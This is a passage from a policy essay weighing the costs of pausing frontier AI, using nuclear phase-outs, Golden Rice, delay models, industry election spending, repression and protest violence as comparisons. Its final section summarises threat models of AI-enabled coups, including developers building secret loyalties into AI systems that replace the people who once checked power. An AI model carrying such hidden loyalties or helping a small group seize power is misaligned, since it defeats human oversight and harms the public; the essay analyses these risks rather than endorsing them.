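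The movement can claim some credit for cheap solar panels, a benefit that hourly plant data don't capture. The coalition that negotiated the phase-out also passed a law in 2000 subsidising wind and solar power, and German demand helped lower the price of panels worldwide. Nobody has worked out how much of that is due to the people who founded the Greens.

### Cold homes in Japan

Japan closed all its reactors after Fukushima and replaced their output with imported fossil fuels, so electricity prices rose, especially in regions that had relied on nuclear power. *The unintended effects from halting nuclear power production* (Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi, 2021) compares regions and finds that where prices rose more, people used less electricity and more of them died in very cold weather. A working paper version estimated at least 1,280 extra deaths between 2011 and 2014 in the 21 largest cities,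 which had 28% of the population. If the rest of Japan responded in the same way, the national figure would be about 4,600.

Radiation from the Fukushima accident killed nobody at the time, and the best-known projection of eventual cancer deaths is about 130. The evacuation was much deadlier. Officials attribute more than 2,000 deaths in Fukushima prefecture to the disaster's aftermath, most of them among old people.

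The price study leaves out air pollution from the extra fuel and deaths in hot weather, so its estimate is too low. *Energy Saving May Kill* (He and Tanaka, 2023) found that hot-weather deaths rose where the government set higher targets for saving electricity. But the price study also doesn't put a value on the accidents that closure may have prevented in a country with many earthquakes. In 2003 three utilities shelved a nuclear plant at Suzu, on the Noto peninsula, after decades of local opposition. On 1 January 2024 a magnitude 7.5 earthquake struck almost directly beneath the town.

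Protest played a smaller part in Japan's reactor closures than in Germany's. Japan's reactors stopped for inspections and stayed shut because of safety rules and reluctant local governments. Large demonstrations in Tokyo in 2012 also made restarting them harder.

### Golden Rice

Golden Rice is genetically modified to contain beta-carotene, which the body turns into vitamin A. Vitamin A deficiency blinds 250,000 to 500,000 children a year, and more than half of them die within a year of losing their sight. The inventors had a prototype in 1999 and meant to give the seeds away, but by 2014 no country had approved the rice.

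Wesseler and Zilberman (2014), in *The economic power of the Golden Rice opposition*, asked how much harm the Indian government must have feared from the rice to justify waiting. In their model a government can approve a crop now or wait until it learns whether its fears are right. It will wait if the feared cost is greater than

*V* × (*μ* + (1 − *q*)*h*) / (*μ* + *h*)

where *V* is the net benefit of approving at once, *μ* the discount rate, *h* the yearly chance that the answer arrives and *q* the chance that the fears prove unfounded. They took *V* as $2.76 billion, *μ* as about 3%, *h* as 10% and *q* as 50%. The feared cost then has to be at least $1.7 billion, or $199 million a year over a decade. They treat that sum as a measure of the opponents' power. They also estimate that the delay from 2002 to 2012 cost India 1.4 million years of healthy life.

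Both results depend on the claim that the rice was ready in 2002. WashU's *No clear path for Golden Rice to reach consumers* reported that Glenn Stone and Dominic Glover, who study rice farming in the Philippines, called that claim "silly". WashU's *Genetically modified Golden Rice falls short on lifesaving promises* reported their finding that breeders were still struggling to match the yields of ordinary varieties. If the rice couldn't have been ready before 2012, the loss over that decade was zero, and the $199 million reflects a technical problem rather than politics.

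Wesseler and Zilberman (2016), in *Golden Rice*, replied that experienced breeders had expected the rice by 2002 and that regulation was the reason breeding was slow. Because officials approved one genetic insertion at a time, breeders had to cross a single line into each local variety instead of trying many at once. That is a reasonable answer, but it doesn't show how much of the ten-year delay regulation caused. Some of the delay was technical, so 1.4 million is best read as an upper limit for their cautious scenario. They had a stronger reply to a second criticism, that vitamin supplements and better diets would do the same job. Such programmes had existed for years, and the deficiency was still common in South Asia and sub-Saharan Africa.

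The Philippines allowed commercial growing of Golden Rice in July 2021. In April 2024 its Court of Appeals revoked the permit, and PhilRice, the state institute that develops the rice, appealed to the Supreme Court.

Approved GM crops carry so little known risk that even a small benefit from Golden Rice would have justified growing it, but people disagree about how dangerous AI is.

### What a halt would cost now

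The first cost of halting frontier AI development would be lost investment. The economist Jason Furman estimated in *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (November 2026) that building data centres has raised US GDP by about 0.3%, and that the boom in share prices brings the total to about 0.6%, or roughly $190 billion in a $32 trillion economy. The effect is small for such a large boom because most of the money buys imported equipment. By comparison, Panama gave up a mine that had produced about 5% of its GDP.

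Furman also calls the productivity gains from AI so far "debatable and not large". A halt would therefore mostly give up future benefits, and their value depends on how good future systems would be.

Savings are at greater risk than GDP. In October 2025 Gita Gopinath, a former deputy head of the IMF, estimated in *The Economist* that a stock market crash as bad as the one in 2000 would cost American households about $20 trillion and foreign investors about $15 trillion. A sudden legal halt could plausibly cause a crash, though not necessarily one that size, since Microsoft, Alphabet and Amazon earn most of their money from products other than AI. Investors may also sell without a ban, as they did this autumn.

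The harm to medicine is harder to estimate. In a Swedish trial of about 106,000 women, radiologists with AI support found 29% more breast cancers than pairs of radiologists without it (Hernström et al., 2025). But they used a specialised program, which a ban on training more capable general systems would not affect. Future systems might find new drugs, but the drugs would still need years of clinical trials. If existing models can already find candidate drugs faster than hospitals can test them, a year's halt would delay cures by much less than a year.

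Supporters of AI also worry about defence. *The Perils of Pausing AI*, an opinion piece in the Washington Free Beacon, argues that no sensible government would give up advanced cybersecurity tools while hackers can download capable models. This is a strong objection to a halt by the United States alone. Under a worldwide halt, defenders would keep their present tools and attackers would stop getting better models, though attackers could still find new uses for old ones.

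A permanent halt might do far more harm. The blogger Scott Alexander puts the chance that AI destroys the world at 20%, but he thinks that without advanced AI there is at least a 50% chance that humanity will be dead or in severe decline within a century. AI Impacts answers that stopping one industry doesn't stop the others. Regulation probably slowed American growth by making nuclear reactors uneconomic, but the economy kept growing for 45 years. That history is a good reply to the idea that everything depends on AI, although electricity had other sources, and there may be no other way to get some of what people hope for from AI.

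### When a year's delay is worth it

A delay of one year is worth its cost if

Δ*p* × *L* > *B*

where Δ*p* is the cut in the chance of catastrophe that the year buys, *L* is what a catastrophe would destroy, and *B* is the benefit people give up by waiting.

Suppose that a catastrophe would kill all 8.2 billion people, and that without one, AI would end death from disease and ageing and prevent nearly all other deaths. About 62 million people die each year, so *B* is 62 million deaths multiplied by the chance that AI goes well. The table applies the rule under two sets of assumptions.

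| | Dangerous AI, productive safety research | Safer AI, slow safety research |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of catastrophe without a delay | 20% | 5% |
| Share of that risk removed by a year's research | One-tenth | One-twentieth |
| Expected deaths avoided by waiting (Δ*p* × *L*) | 164 million | About 20 million |
| Expected deaths from waiting (*B*) | 50 million | 59 million |
| Better choice | Wait | Go ahead |

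On the first set of assumptions, people should wait about ten years, until the risk has fallen to around 7%, and on the second they shouldn't wait at all. But if AI would prevent only one death in ten, *B* falls to five or six million and waiting is better in both columns. So the result depends on AI's benefits as much as on its dangers.

Whether a long delay is justified also depends on whose lives count. If the loss, *L*, includes everyone who might be born in the future, it becomes so large that almost any reduction in risk justifies a long delay. But a pause that doesn't reduce the risk isn't justified, however large *L* is.

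### Bostrom's case for a short pause

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* (2014) made many people afraid of uncontrolled AI, has now worked out the rule in much more detail, counting only people alive today. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares building superintelligence to risky heart surgery on a patient who will otherwise die. He takes the average person to have 40 years left. After a successful launch, everyone would face the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, which means living for about 1,400 more years. If the only choice is between launching now and never, launching at a risk of *x* lengthens the average life when

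(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any risk below 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33%.

Bostrom then considers the option of waiting while safety research reduces the risk. In most of the cases he considers, the best delay is less than ten years. It is short when safety research is very fast, because the risk soon falls, or very slow, because waiting achieves little. Caring less about the distant future makes the best delay longer, unless life after the launch would also be much better than life now. He favours moving quickly until a superintelligent system exists, then pausing for some months or a few years before using it widely, because researchers could learn most about its safety by studying the system itself.

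That is almost the opposite of what campaigners want and of Barnett's advice to halt before a dangerous model exists. Bostrom's pause works only if, during the tests, the company holding the system can keep it contained and its rivals don't catch up. He accepts that a badly run pause could do more harm than good.

Bostrom's figures also overstate the deaths from short delays. If people have an average of 40 years left to live and the death rate is constant, one person in 40, or 2.5%, dies each year. The real proportion is under 0.8%, because most people alive are young. At his rate, waiting would cause 164 million deaths in the first column of the table above, exactly as many as it would prevent.

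Maximising average life expectancy also has odd results. A 97% chance that everybody dies gives the same average as killing 97% of people for certain so that the remaining 3% can live for 1,400 years. Hardly anybody would agree to the second, so average length of life can't be the only thing that matters.

In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Häggström reads Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* as mostly a case for rushing. He calls that position abhorrent in present circumstances because he thinks AI may kill him before he reaches 65. He is 58, an age at which Bostrom's argument might be expected to appeal. Bostrom wrote in an introductory note to the online version that deciding on the best timeline overall would require considering other important factors that he had left out, including the aim of minimising the risk of extinction.

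### Jones on growth and extinction

Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, asked in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024) how much risk people should accept in order to become richer. In his main example, AI makes incomes grow by 10% a year but carries a 1% chance of extinction in each year of use. People should go on using it as long as

*g* > *δ* × *v*

where *g* is the growth rate, *δ* the yearly risk, and *v* the value of a year of life measured in years of income. Jones starts *v* at 6, so the risk costs 6% of income a year and the growth is worth it. As people get richer, extra money matters less to them and staying alive matters more, so *v* rises. They should stop when it reaches 10.

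When people should stop depends on how quickly the satisfaction they get from extra income levels off. If each doubling of income adds the same amount of satisfaction, they should use AI for 40 years, which would make them 55 times as rich but carry a one-in-three risk of extinction. If satisfaction levels off somewhat faster, at a rate many economists consider realistic, they should stop after four and a half years, with incomes up 57% and a 4% risk. Jones also found that people should accept far more risk if AI lengthens lives as well as raising incomes.

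He assumes in his example that people can switch AI off whenever they like and keep the wealth it has created. He also assumes that the risk each year stays the same, so a pause to make AI safer has no value in the example.

The people who decide may accept more risk than everyone else wants. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, an earlier essay, found that a risk of a few per cent could be a reasonable gamble for humanity, but that selfish decision-makers who want to prolong their own lives have reason to accept worse odds. Better safety methods could then encourage them to launch sooner.

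### Whether progress piles up during a pause

Some opponents of a pause expect it to end with a dangerous jump. Factories would keep making chips and researchers would keep finding better methods, even though nobody could use them to train a larger model. Suppose that the compute used in the largest training run normally quadruples each year, and that better methods triple what a given amount of compute can do each year. After a two-year pause, the first new run could be 16 × 9 = 144 times as effective as the last one before it. Without the pause, developers would have reached the same level in steps, with time to study each system.

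The history of nuclear power supports AI Impacts' view that a long pause drives money and talent away. In 1973 American officials expected nuclear power to supply 55.8% of the country's electricity by 2000. The actual share was about 20%, and no burst of delayed inventions followed. Countries building reactors today still use types designed before 1970. GM research in Europe also shrank during the moratorium.

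The pause in nuclear testing from 1958 to 1961 had the opposite result. Weapons designers kept their jobs, and the Soviet Union tested the largest bomb ever within two months of the pause ending. The result depends on whether somebody keeps paying people to prepare. During an AI pause, companies could still sell access to their existing models, and they would have good reason to buy more chips to serve those customers. They could switch those chips to training the day the pause ended. A short pause would therefore probably lead to a jump in AI capabilities once it ended, though one lasting decades might not.

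A government could avoid most of the jump in AI capabilities after a halt by raising the permitted size of training runs a little each year instead of lifting the limit all at once. The research ban and chip limits in Scher and colleagues' proposed treaty would shrink the jump further by slowing the build-up of better algorithms and chips during the halt, but they would also make the halt more expensive.

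### Who would lose and who would gain

If advanced AI would bring cures, old and seriously ill people would lose most from a delay, because many of them would die before it ended. Bostrom says the same of people who are poor or unhappy, who have less to lose if AI goes badly. Young people with comfortable lives would lose less by waiting. But he assumes in his calculations that everyone gets the benefits, and new medicine usually reaches the poor late. Drug combinations that made HIV survivable came into use in rich countries in 1996. In 2003, of some four million people in sub-Saharan Africa who needed treatment, only about 100,000 were getting it.

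Investors would lose money at once. The richest tenth of American households own close to nine-tenths of American-held shares, but a crash would also hurt pension savers. Taiwan and South Korea, which make most of the advanced chips and memory, would lose export orders. In the United States, construction workers and electricians would lose well-paid jobs, and some towns would lose tax revenue they had counted on.

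People who would have lost their jobs to future systems would benefit, at least for a time. Households near planned data centres would avoid higher electricity bills. If the United States stopped alone, Chinese developers would gain customers. A worldwide freeze would help today's leading companies in one respect, because nobody could overtake them by training a better model. Germany's nuclear phase-out also helped some companies in the industry. World Nuclear News reported that it raised prices, so most electricity producers earned more at their customers' expense.

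Governments sometimes compensate the owners of facilities they close. In 2021 Germany agreed to pay four energy companies about €2.4 billion for shutting their reactors early. American courts seldom make the government pay when a law bans a profitable activity but lets the owners keep their property. AI investors would therefore probably bear most of their own losses unless Congress chose to cover some of them.

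## Concessions, repression and violence

Investors and governments with this much to lose have good reason to act before a movement wins. Often they lose least by giving it a little of what it wants.

### Concessions that cost little

The sociologist William Gamson studied 53 American protest groups active between 1800 and 1945 for *The Strategy of Social Protest* (1975). He asked whether each group's opponents had accepted it as a legitimate voice, and whether its supporters had gained new benefits. Twenty groups achieved both and 22 achieved neither. Five won recognition but no benefits, which he called co-optation. The other six won benefits for their supporters but no recognition, which he called pre-emption. Either outcome can weaken a movement, since co-opted leaders have a position to protect and pre-empted supporters have less reason to take part.

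The Dutch government came close to co-opting its opponents on nuclear power. In 1981 it opened the Broad Social Discussion, a national consultation with about two years of public meetings and surveys. Most participants opposed new reactors. In 1985 the government decided to build at least two anyway, and it postponed the decision only because of Chernobyl. The Dutch consultation shows why Pull the Plug insists that citizens' assemblies on AI be legally binding.

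### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX's xAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Trump administration uses "super intelligence" to mean all AI. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that the companies promised "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent board oversight. President Trump called the accord "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it.

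On 3 December the companies and the administration's AI task force set deadlines for four goals of an accord that *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (Political Wire, 2026) describes as nonbinding. The companies are to hire outside auditors by 31 December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reported that dates for control standards and board reviews follow in January.

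The accord was probably not a concession to the movement. It came three weeks after the warnings from Anthropic's staff and "as calls mount for tighter guardrails" (CBS News, *Trump and major AI executives sign "morally binding" voluntary controls*, 2026). But Basu presents it as Washington's response to a run of safety failures at the companies. The first national walkout in the United States was still three weeks away, so street protest probably had little to do with it.

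The accord also gave campaigners no part of a pause, since an auditor can report a problem but can't stop a training run. TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact* (2026) reports that Trump backed more data centres at the same time, and The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) reports that he turned down calls for such cooperation. Critics in Common Dreams' *'As Dangerous As It Is Absurd'* (2026) dismissed the accord as self-policing.

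The White House accord hasn't visibly reduced support for the movement so far. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026), a newsletter that reported it, also announced the launch of Team Human, a campaign for an international agreement to slow AI down. The walkout, the data centre votes, the lawsuit against the developers and PauseAI's largest march all came later. Some of September's new sign-ups may have decided that somebody was now dealing with the problem, which would help explain why so few of them marched, but nobody has asked them.

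The accord's effect on legislators could be larger. David Sacks, Trump's adviser, said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety, which is a convenient reason to pass no law. Dario Amodei of Anthropic called the accord only "a start", and its text mentions future "laws or regulations". Much depends on the auditors, whom the companies will choose and presumably pay. If an auditor published a damaging report, campaigners could cite someone the companies themselves had hired, and Congress would find it easier to make existing audits compulsory than to create a new system. If the reports stay private, the accord will mostly help people who want to leave things as they are.

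### What the industry's election money bought

The AI industry was meanwhile preparing to fight regulation by spending on elections. Leading the Future, launched in August 2025, is a network of super PACs, committees that can spend without limit on American elections as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. It wants light regulation and a single set of national rules that overrides state laws. Its main donors are the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and his wife Anna. The *Leading the Future* page of writer Molly White's Citation Needed tracker puts the network's spending at $37.6 million in 50 races.

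The network copied Fairshake, which the cryptocurrency industry used in 2024. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, describes the method as building a huge fund, punishing candidates who favour regulation and rewarding friends in both parties. The aim is to scare politicians, so one expensive defeat can influence hundreds of people who are never attacked themselves.

Leading the Future spent about $8 million against Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had co-written the state's AI safety law, in the June Democratic primary for a seat in Congress. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that Public First, a rival network with significant backing from Anthropic, spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores finished second to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety. Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail*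 (2026) quotes a critic who thought Leading the Future's failure to celebrate showed that it knew it hadn't caused Bores's defeat.

In November the network also lost its largest bet, about $5 million on the Republican Darline Graham in South Carolina's Senate race. Her opponent, Annie Andrews, had nicknamed her "Data Center Darline". Otherwise the network mostly avoided close contests. Sledge calculated in late October that only 5% of direct spending by the AI super PACs had gone to contested general election races.

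The network won some races, but this is weak evidence of public support for its views. Chris Gober won a Republican primary in Texas with about $372,000 in support from the network. The Texas Tribune (2026) reported that an advertisement supporting Gober called him a "MAGA warrior" and praised investment in technology to "defeat China", but never explicitly mentioned AI. Win rates are also misleading because they count races in which the backed candidate was already the favourite. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, found that Fairshake won all 74 such races but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones.

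In White's election-night tally, *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (2026), the two industries' side had lost nine of the twelve competitive races then called. Most of the $250 million came from crypto, so the tally exaggerates the AI industry's own losses. Even so, Sam Altman said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. Ruddock notes that Build American AI, an affiliate that does not have to name its donors, spent heavily in Ohio, where all ten city and village limits on data centres passed.

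This may not happen again. At this year's planned rate of investment, Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta would together spend $37.6 million in less than half an hour. The industry could easily spend ten times as much in 2028, on advertisements about jobs or China that never mention data centres. It can also draw on people whose income depends on AI, such as employees, contractors and the firms that run its infrastructure. Jedlička expects them to form a bloc of "AI-loyalists". Construction unions that want data centres are an early example, and politicians will find voters like these harder to dismiss than a super PAC.

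### Police at the fence

France used force against opponents of nuclear power at Creys-Malville, near Lyon, where it was building Superphénix, a reactor designed to produce more plutonium than it consumed. On 31 July 1977 about 60,000 people marched towards the site, although the prefect had banned demonstrations around it. About 5,000 police were waiting. Most of the marchers were peaceful, but some had brought helmets and petrol bombs. The police fired tear gas and then stun grenades, one of which killed Vital Michalon, a 31-year-old physics teacher. About a hundred people were hurt, and two protesters and a gendarme lost a hand or a foot.

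The French movement never recovered as a national force. Its members blamed one another as well as the police, and many people who had come with their families stayed away from later protests. Superphénix began supplying electricity in 1986. It closed only after the 1997 election, when the Socialists needed the Greens as coalition partners. By then the reactor had been out of order for much of its life.

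West German police fought similar battles with protesters at Brokdorf in November 1976 and at Grohnde in March 1977, where hundreds were injured. That September, police stopped trains and searched buses across the country to keep people away from the reactor at Kalkar. The West German movement changed its methods and kept growing. In March 1979 about 100,000 people marched peacefully in Hanover against a plant at Gorleben for reprocessing used nuclear fuel, and in May Lower Saxony's conservative premier, Ernst Albrecht, said he could not push the plant through politically.

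At Wackersdorf in Bavaria, where the industry then tried to build the same kind of plant, police dropped tear gas from helicopters in 1986. Conservative villagers who had never protested before took the demonstrators' side. The companies gave up in 1989, mainly because a French plant could do the work more cheaply.

When police kept them out of a nuclear site, German protesters could still turn to the courts or the Greens, which probably explains most of the difference from France. The constitutional court also protected the right to protest, ruling in a 1985 case about Brokdorf that the authorities may not ban a peaceful march merely because a minority might turn violent.

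Christian Davenport, an American political scientist, found that governments reliably respond to protest with repression, but that studies of its effect on later protest have reported increases, decreases and no change. In a 1997 study of the German far right, Ruud Koopmans found that protest tended to increase after police used force at demonstrations and to decrease after bans and trials. The far right is very different from the anti-nuclear movement, so the result may not apply to it, but it is plausible that an arrest on the street makes people angry while a court case months later wears them out.

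The authorities have mostly used ordinary criminal law against AI protesters. Members of Stop AI, a small San Francisco group that wants a permanent ban on AI as capable as people, faced trial for blocking OpenAI's doors. An investigator for their public defender walked on stage during a public event in November 2025 to serve Altman with a subpoena (Morgan 2026). The group wanted a jury to hear about the danger of human extinction from AI, and a prosecution can give a small group publicity that it couldn't otherwise get.

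Governments could go much further by using laws passed in response to other protests. About twenty American states have raised the penalties for trespassing on "critical infrastructure" since 2017, mostly in reaction to protests against oil pipelines. A 2023 British law makes interfering with "key national infrastructure" punishable by up to a year in prison. Ministers can extend the law's list of sites by regulation, and in January 2026 MPs voted to add life science sites such as animal-testing laboratories. Adding data centres would require a similar vote.

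Companies can also sue protest groups. In March 2025 a North Dakota jury ordered Greenpeace to pay a pipeline company more than $660 million over protests there, and a judge later cut the award by about half. PauseAI could not survive a judgment 1% as large.

### When protesters turn violent

Political scientist Omar Wasow's *Agenda Seeding* (2020) is the best-known study of how violence by protesters affects voters. Wasow mapped protests led by Black Americans between 1960 and 1972 and compared how nearby counties voted in presidential elections. Counties close to peaceful protests moved towards the Democrats by 1.6 to 2.5 percentage points. Peaceful protests influenced newspapers and Congress most when police or vigilantes attacked them. After violence by protesters, newspapers wrote more about crime and disorder, and nearby white voters moved towards the Republicans.

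Violence might have broken out in places that were already turning Republican, so Wasow used rainfall to check whether the violence itself changed votes. After Martin Luther King was murdered in April 1968, there were fewer riots where it rained, and rain that week should not otherwise affect how people voted in November. Wasow estimates that violent protest moved 1.5 to 7.9% of white voters towards the Republicans. Richard Nixon won the popular vote by less than one point, and Wasow concludes that the violence probably decided the election.

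The wide range calls for caution. A single storm covers hundreds of counties, so the data contain far fewer independent comparisons than counties. Enos, Kaufman and Sands (2019) found a different effect from the 1992 Los Angeles riot, after which people living nearby became more willing to vote for spending on public schools. Gamson's results also complicate the case against violence. The few groups in his sample that used violence did better than the peaceful ones, and the groups that only suffered violence won nothing. He thought the successful groups had used violence because they were already winning. But later work on whole uprisings found that unarmed campaigns won twice as often as armed ones.

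In *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (2022), Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg tested how a radical group affects support for a moderate group in the same movement. They ran two online experiments with 2,772 people. Participants read about a moderate animal rights or climate group. Some also read about a second group in the same movement, and the researchers varied whether its aims or its methods were extreme. When the second group used methods such as destroying property, participants thought the moderate group less radical and supported it more. Extreme aims alone did not have this effect.

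The radicals themselves lose support. In earlier experiments, the same three researchers found that when anti-racist protesters attacked white nationalists, people thought less of the anti-racists and more of the white nationalists. The two results are consistent if only groups that the public sees as separate from the violence benefit from it. All these experiments measured opinions minutes after people had read a short text, so the results are a poor guide to how a killing would affect a movement over several years.

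Most field evidence concerns disruption that hurt nobody. Transformer cites Insulate Britain, whose members blocked motorways in 2021 and were very unpopular. The group said it had failed, but Social Change Lab credits it with making home insulation a prominent issue, and more moderate groups then won changes in policy. Cathy Rogers of Social Change Lab told Transformer that violence can bring down a whole movement, because all of it "feels tarnished".

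### The killings at Lemóniz

Violence seems to have helped stop one nuclear plant. The Spanish utility Iberduero began building two reactors at Lemóniz, on the Basque coast near Bilbao, in 1972. In July 1977 perhaps 200,000 people marched against the plant in Bilbao. ETA, an armed group fighting for Basque independence, then took up the cause. Its bombs killed two workers at the plant in 1978 and a third in 1979. In January 1981 it kidnapped the chief engineer, José María Ryan, demanded the plant's demolition within a week, and murdered him when the deadline passed. Huge crowds of Basques, including many opponents of the reactors, demonstrated against ETA. In May 1982 ETA murdered Ángel Pascual, who was in charge of the project. Technical staff then refused to return, and Iberduero suspended the work.

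The Socialist government's moratorium made the stop permanent in 1984, but the government had other reasons for it. Electricity demand had grown more slowly than planners expected, the utilities were deep in debt, and the Socialists had promised to cut the nuclear programme. The moratorium also halted two reactors at Valdecaballeros in Extremadura and one at Trillo, east of Madrid, where ETA had killed nobody.

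Spain would therefore probably have cancelled several reactors without the murders. But the first Lemóniz reactor was close to completion, and governments usually finish plants at that stage. The killings of five people probably influenced which reactors Spain gave up more than how many. Households paid for the abandoned plants through their electricity bills until 2015.

ETA's success in halting the Lemóniz nuclear plant does not show that violence works as a method. ETA had already terrorised the region for years in pursuit of independence, which it never won. It could halt Lemóniz because the project depended on one site within its reach, whereas AI developers work in many cities and several countries. Their governments would most likely respond to murders by guarding the laboratories, moving the work into secret programmes that the public could not inspect, and treating peaceful campaigners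 as suspects.

### Threats and attacks over AI

In November 2025 OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices because it feared a threat from an activist whom Stop AI had just expelled. Morgan reports that a member of Stop AI had warned the police as a precaution, and that others in the group knew of no specific threat. Stop AI and PauseAI both condemned violence at once. PauseAI, which already banned all illegal activity, stressed that it had no connection with the activist.

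In April 2026 attackers targeted the homes of an AI company's chief executive and of an Indianapolis councillor who had supported a data centre. Nobody was hurt, and PauseAI condemned the attack on the executive.

The extinction message makes this problem harder, because somebody who believes that a few companies are about to kill everyone may conclude that anything is justified. An adviser to Stop AI responded to the lockdown by asking people to stop saying that AI might kill everyone by 2027. The group had already begun to talk more about weapons, surveillance and jobs, partly because its new leader thought frightened people shut down. PauseAI can't drop the subject so easily, because its case for a pause rests on the risk of extinction. It can enforce its rules and argue that an attack would mostly help the other side, as the evidence from the 1960s suggests.

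### Rulers who need fewer people

Whether rulers repress a movement or make concessions depends on how much they need the public, and AI may reduce that need. In their paper on gradual disempowerment, Kulveit and colleagues argue that states have served their citizens partly because they need people to pay taxes, fight wars and staff government offices. If AI did most of the work, a state could tax the companies that owned the systems instead. It could then ignore its people, as an oil-rich monarchy can. This could happen without anyone planning it, because each government and company would replace people wherever AI was cheaper, and competition would force reluctant ones to follow.

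In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar warn of a faster danger, a coup carried out with AI. They point out that people who seize power have always needed thousands of others to cooperate. The Moscow coup of August 1991 failed partly because special forces would not storm the Russian parliament. AI systems that could fight, spy and administer would remove that check. They describe three dangers: a head of state could deploy systems loyal to one person, a developer could build in secret loyalties, or a small group could have sole access to systems far better than everyone else's at hacking or strategy.

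Under Acemoglu and Robinson's theory, automated surveillance and policing would weaken protest by reducing a government's expected loss from refusing protesters' demands. In the example based on that theory, a government moved a data centre, at a cost of 10 units, because refusing carried an expected loss of 50. If automation cut the chance of revolution from 5% to 0.5%, the expected loss from refusing would fall to 5 units, and the government would leave the data centre where it was.

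There is already some evidence that surveillance can reduce unrest. In *AI-tocracy* (2023), Martin Beraja and colleagues matched records of unrest in China with government contracts for facial recognition. Local governments bought more of it after protests, and places that had bought more later had less unrest. The companies that won the contracts also developed more products afterward, so the unrest ended up helping the AI industry. But cameras did not prevent the covid protests of November 2022, which spread through some of the most heavily watched cities in the world.

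Jedlička criticises Kulveit and colleagues for assuming that security forces equipped with AI would contain a revolution. He thinks resistance may be better organised than in the past, because many of those who lose their jobs will be skilled professionals. This is a good reason to expect protest, but a weaker one to expect it to succeed if strikes have lost their force.

Democracies have a better defence, because a vote counts the same whether or not the voter has a job. The voters who rejected data centres in November did not need to threaten a strike. An election still depends on officials who will count the votes and soldiers who will obey the winner, and Davidson and colleagues fear that AI could replace them. But police work involves a lot of physical work among unpredictable people, so governments will probably automate surveillance and paperwork long before they can do without officers.

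Developers could also train AI systems to refuse orders, as some soldiers have. Under Anthropic's published principles, Claude should refuse to help anyone, including Anthropic, seize power illegitimately. How long such limits last depends on the customer. In February 2026 Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, and President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's products.
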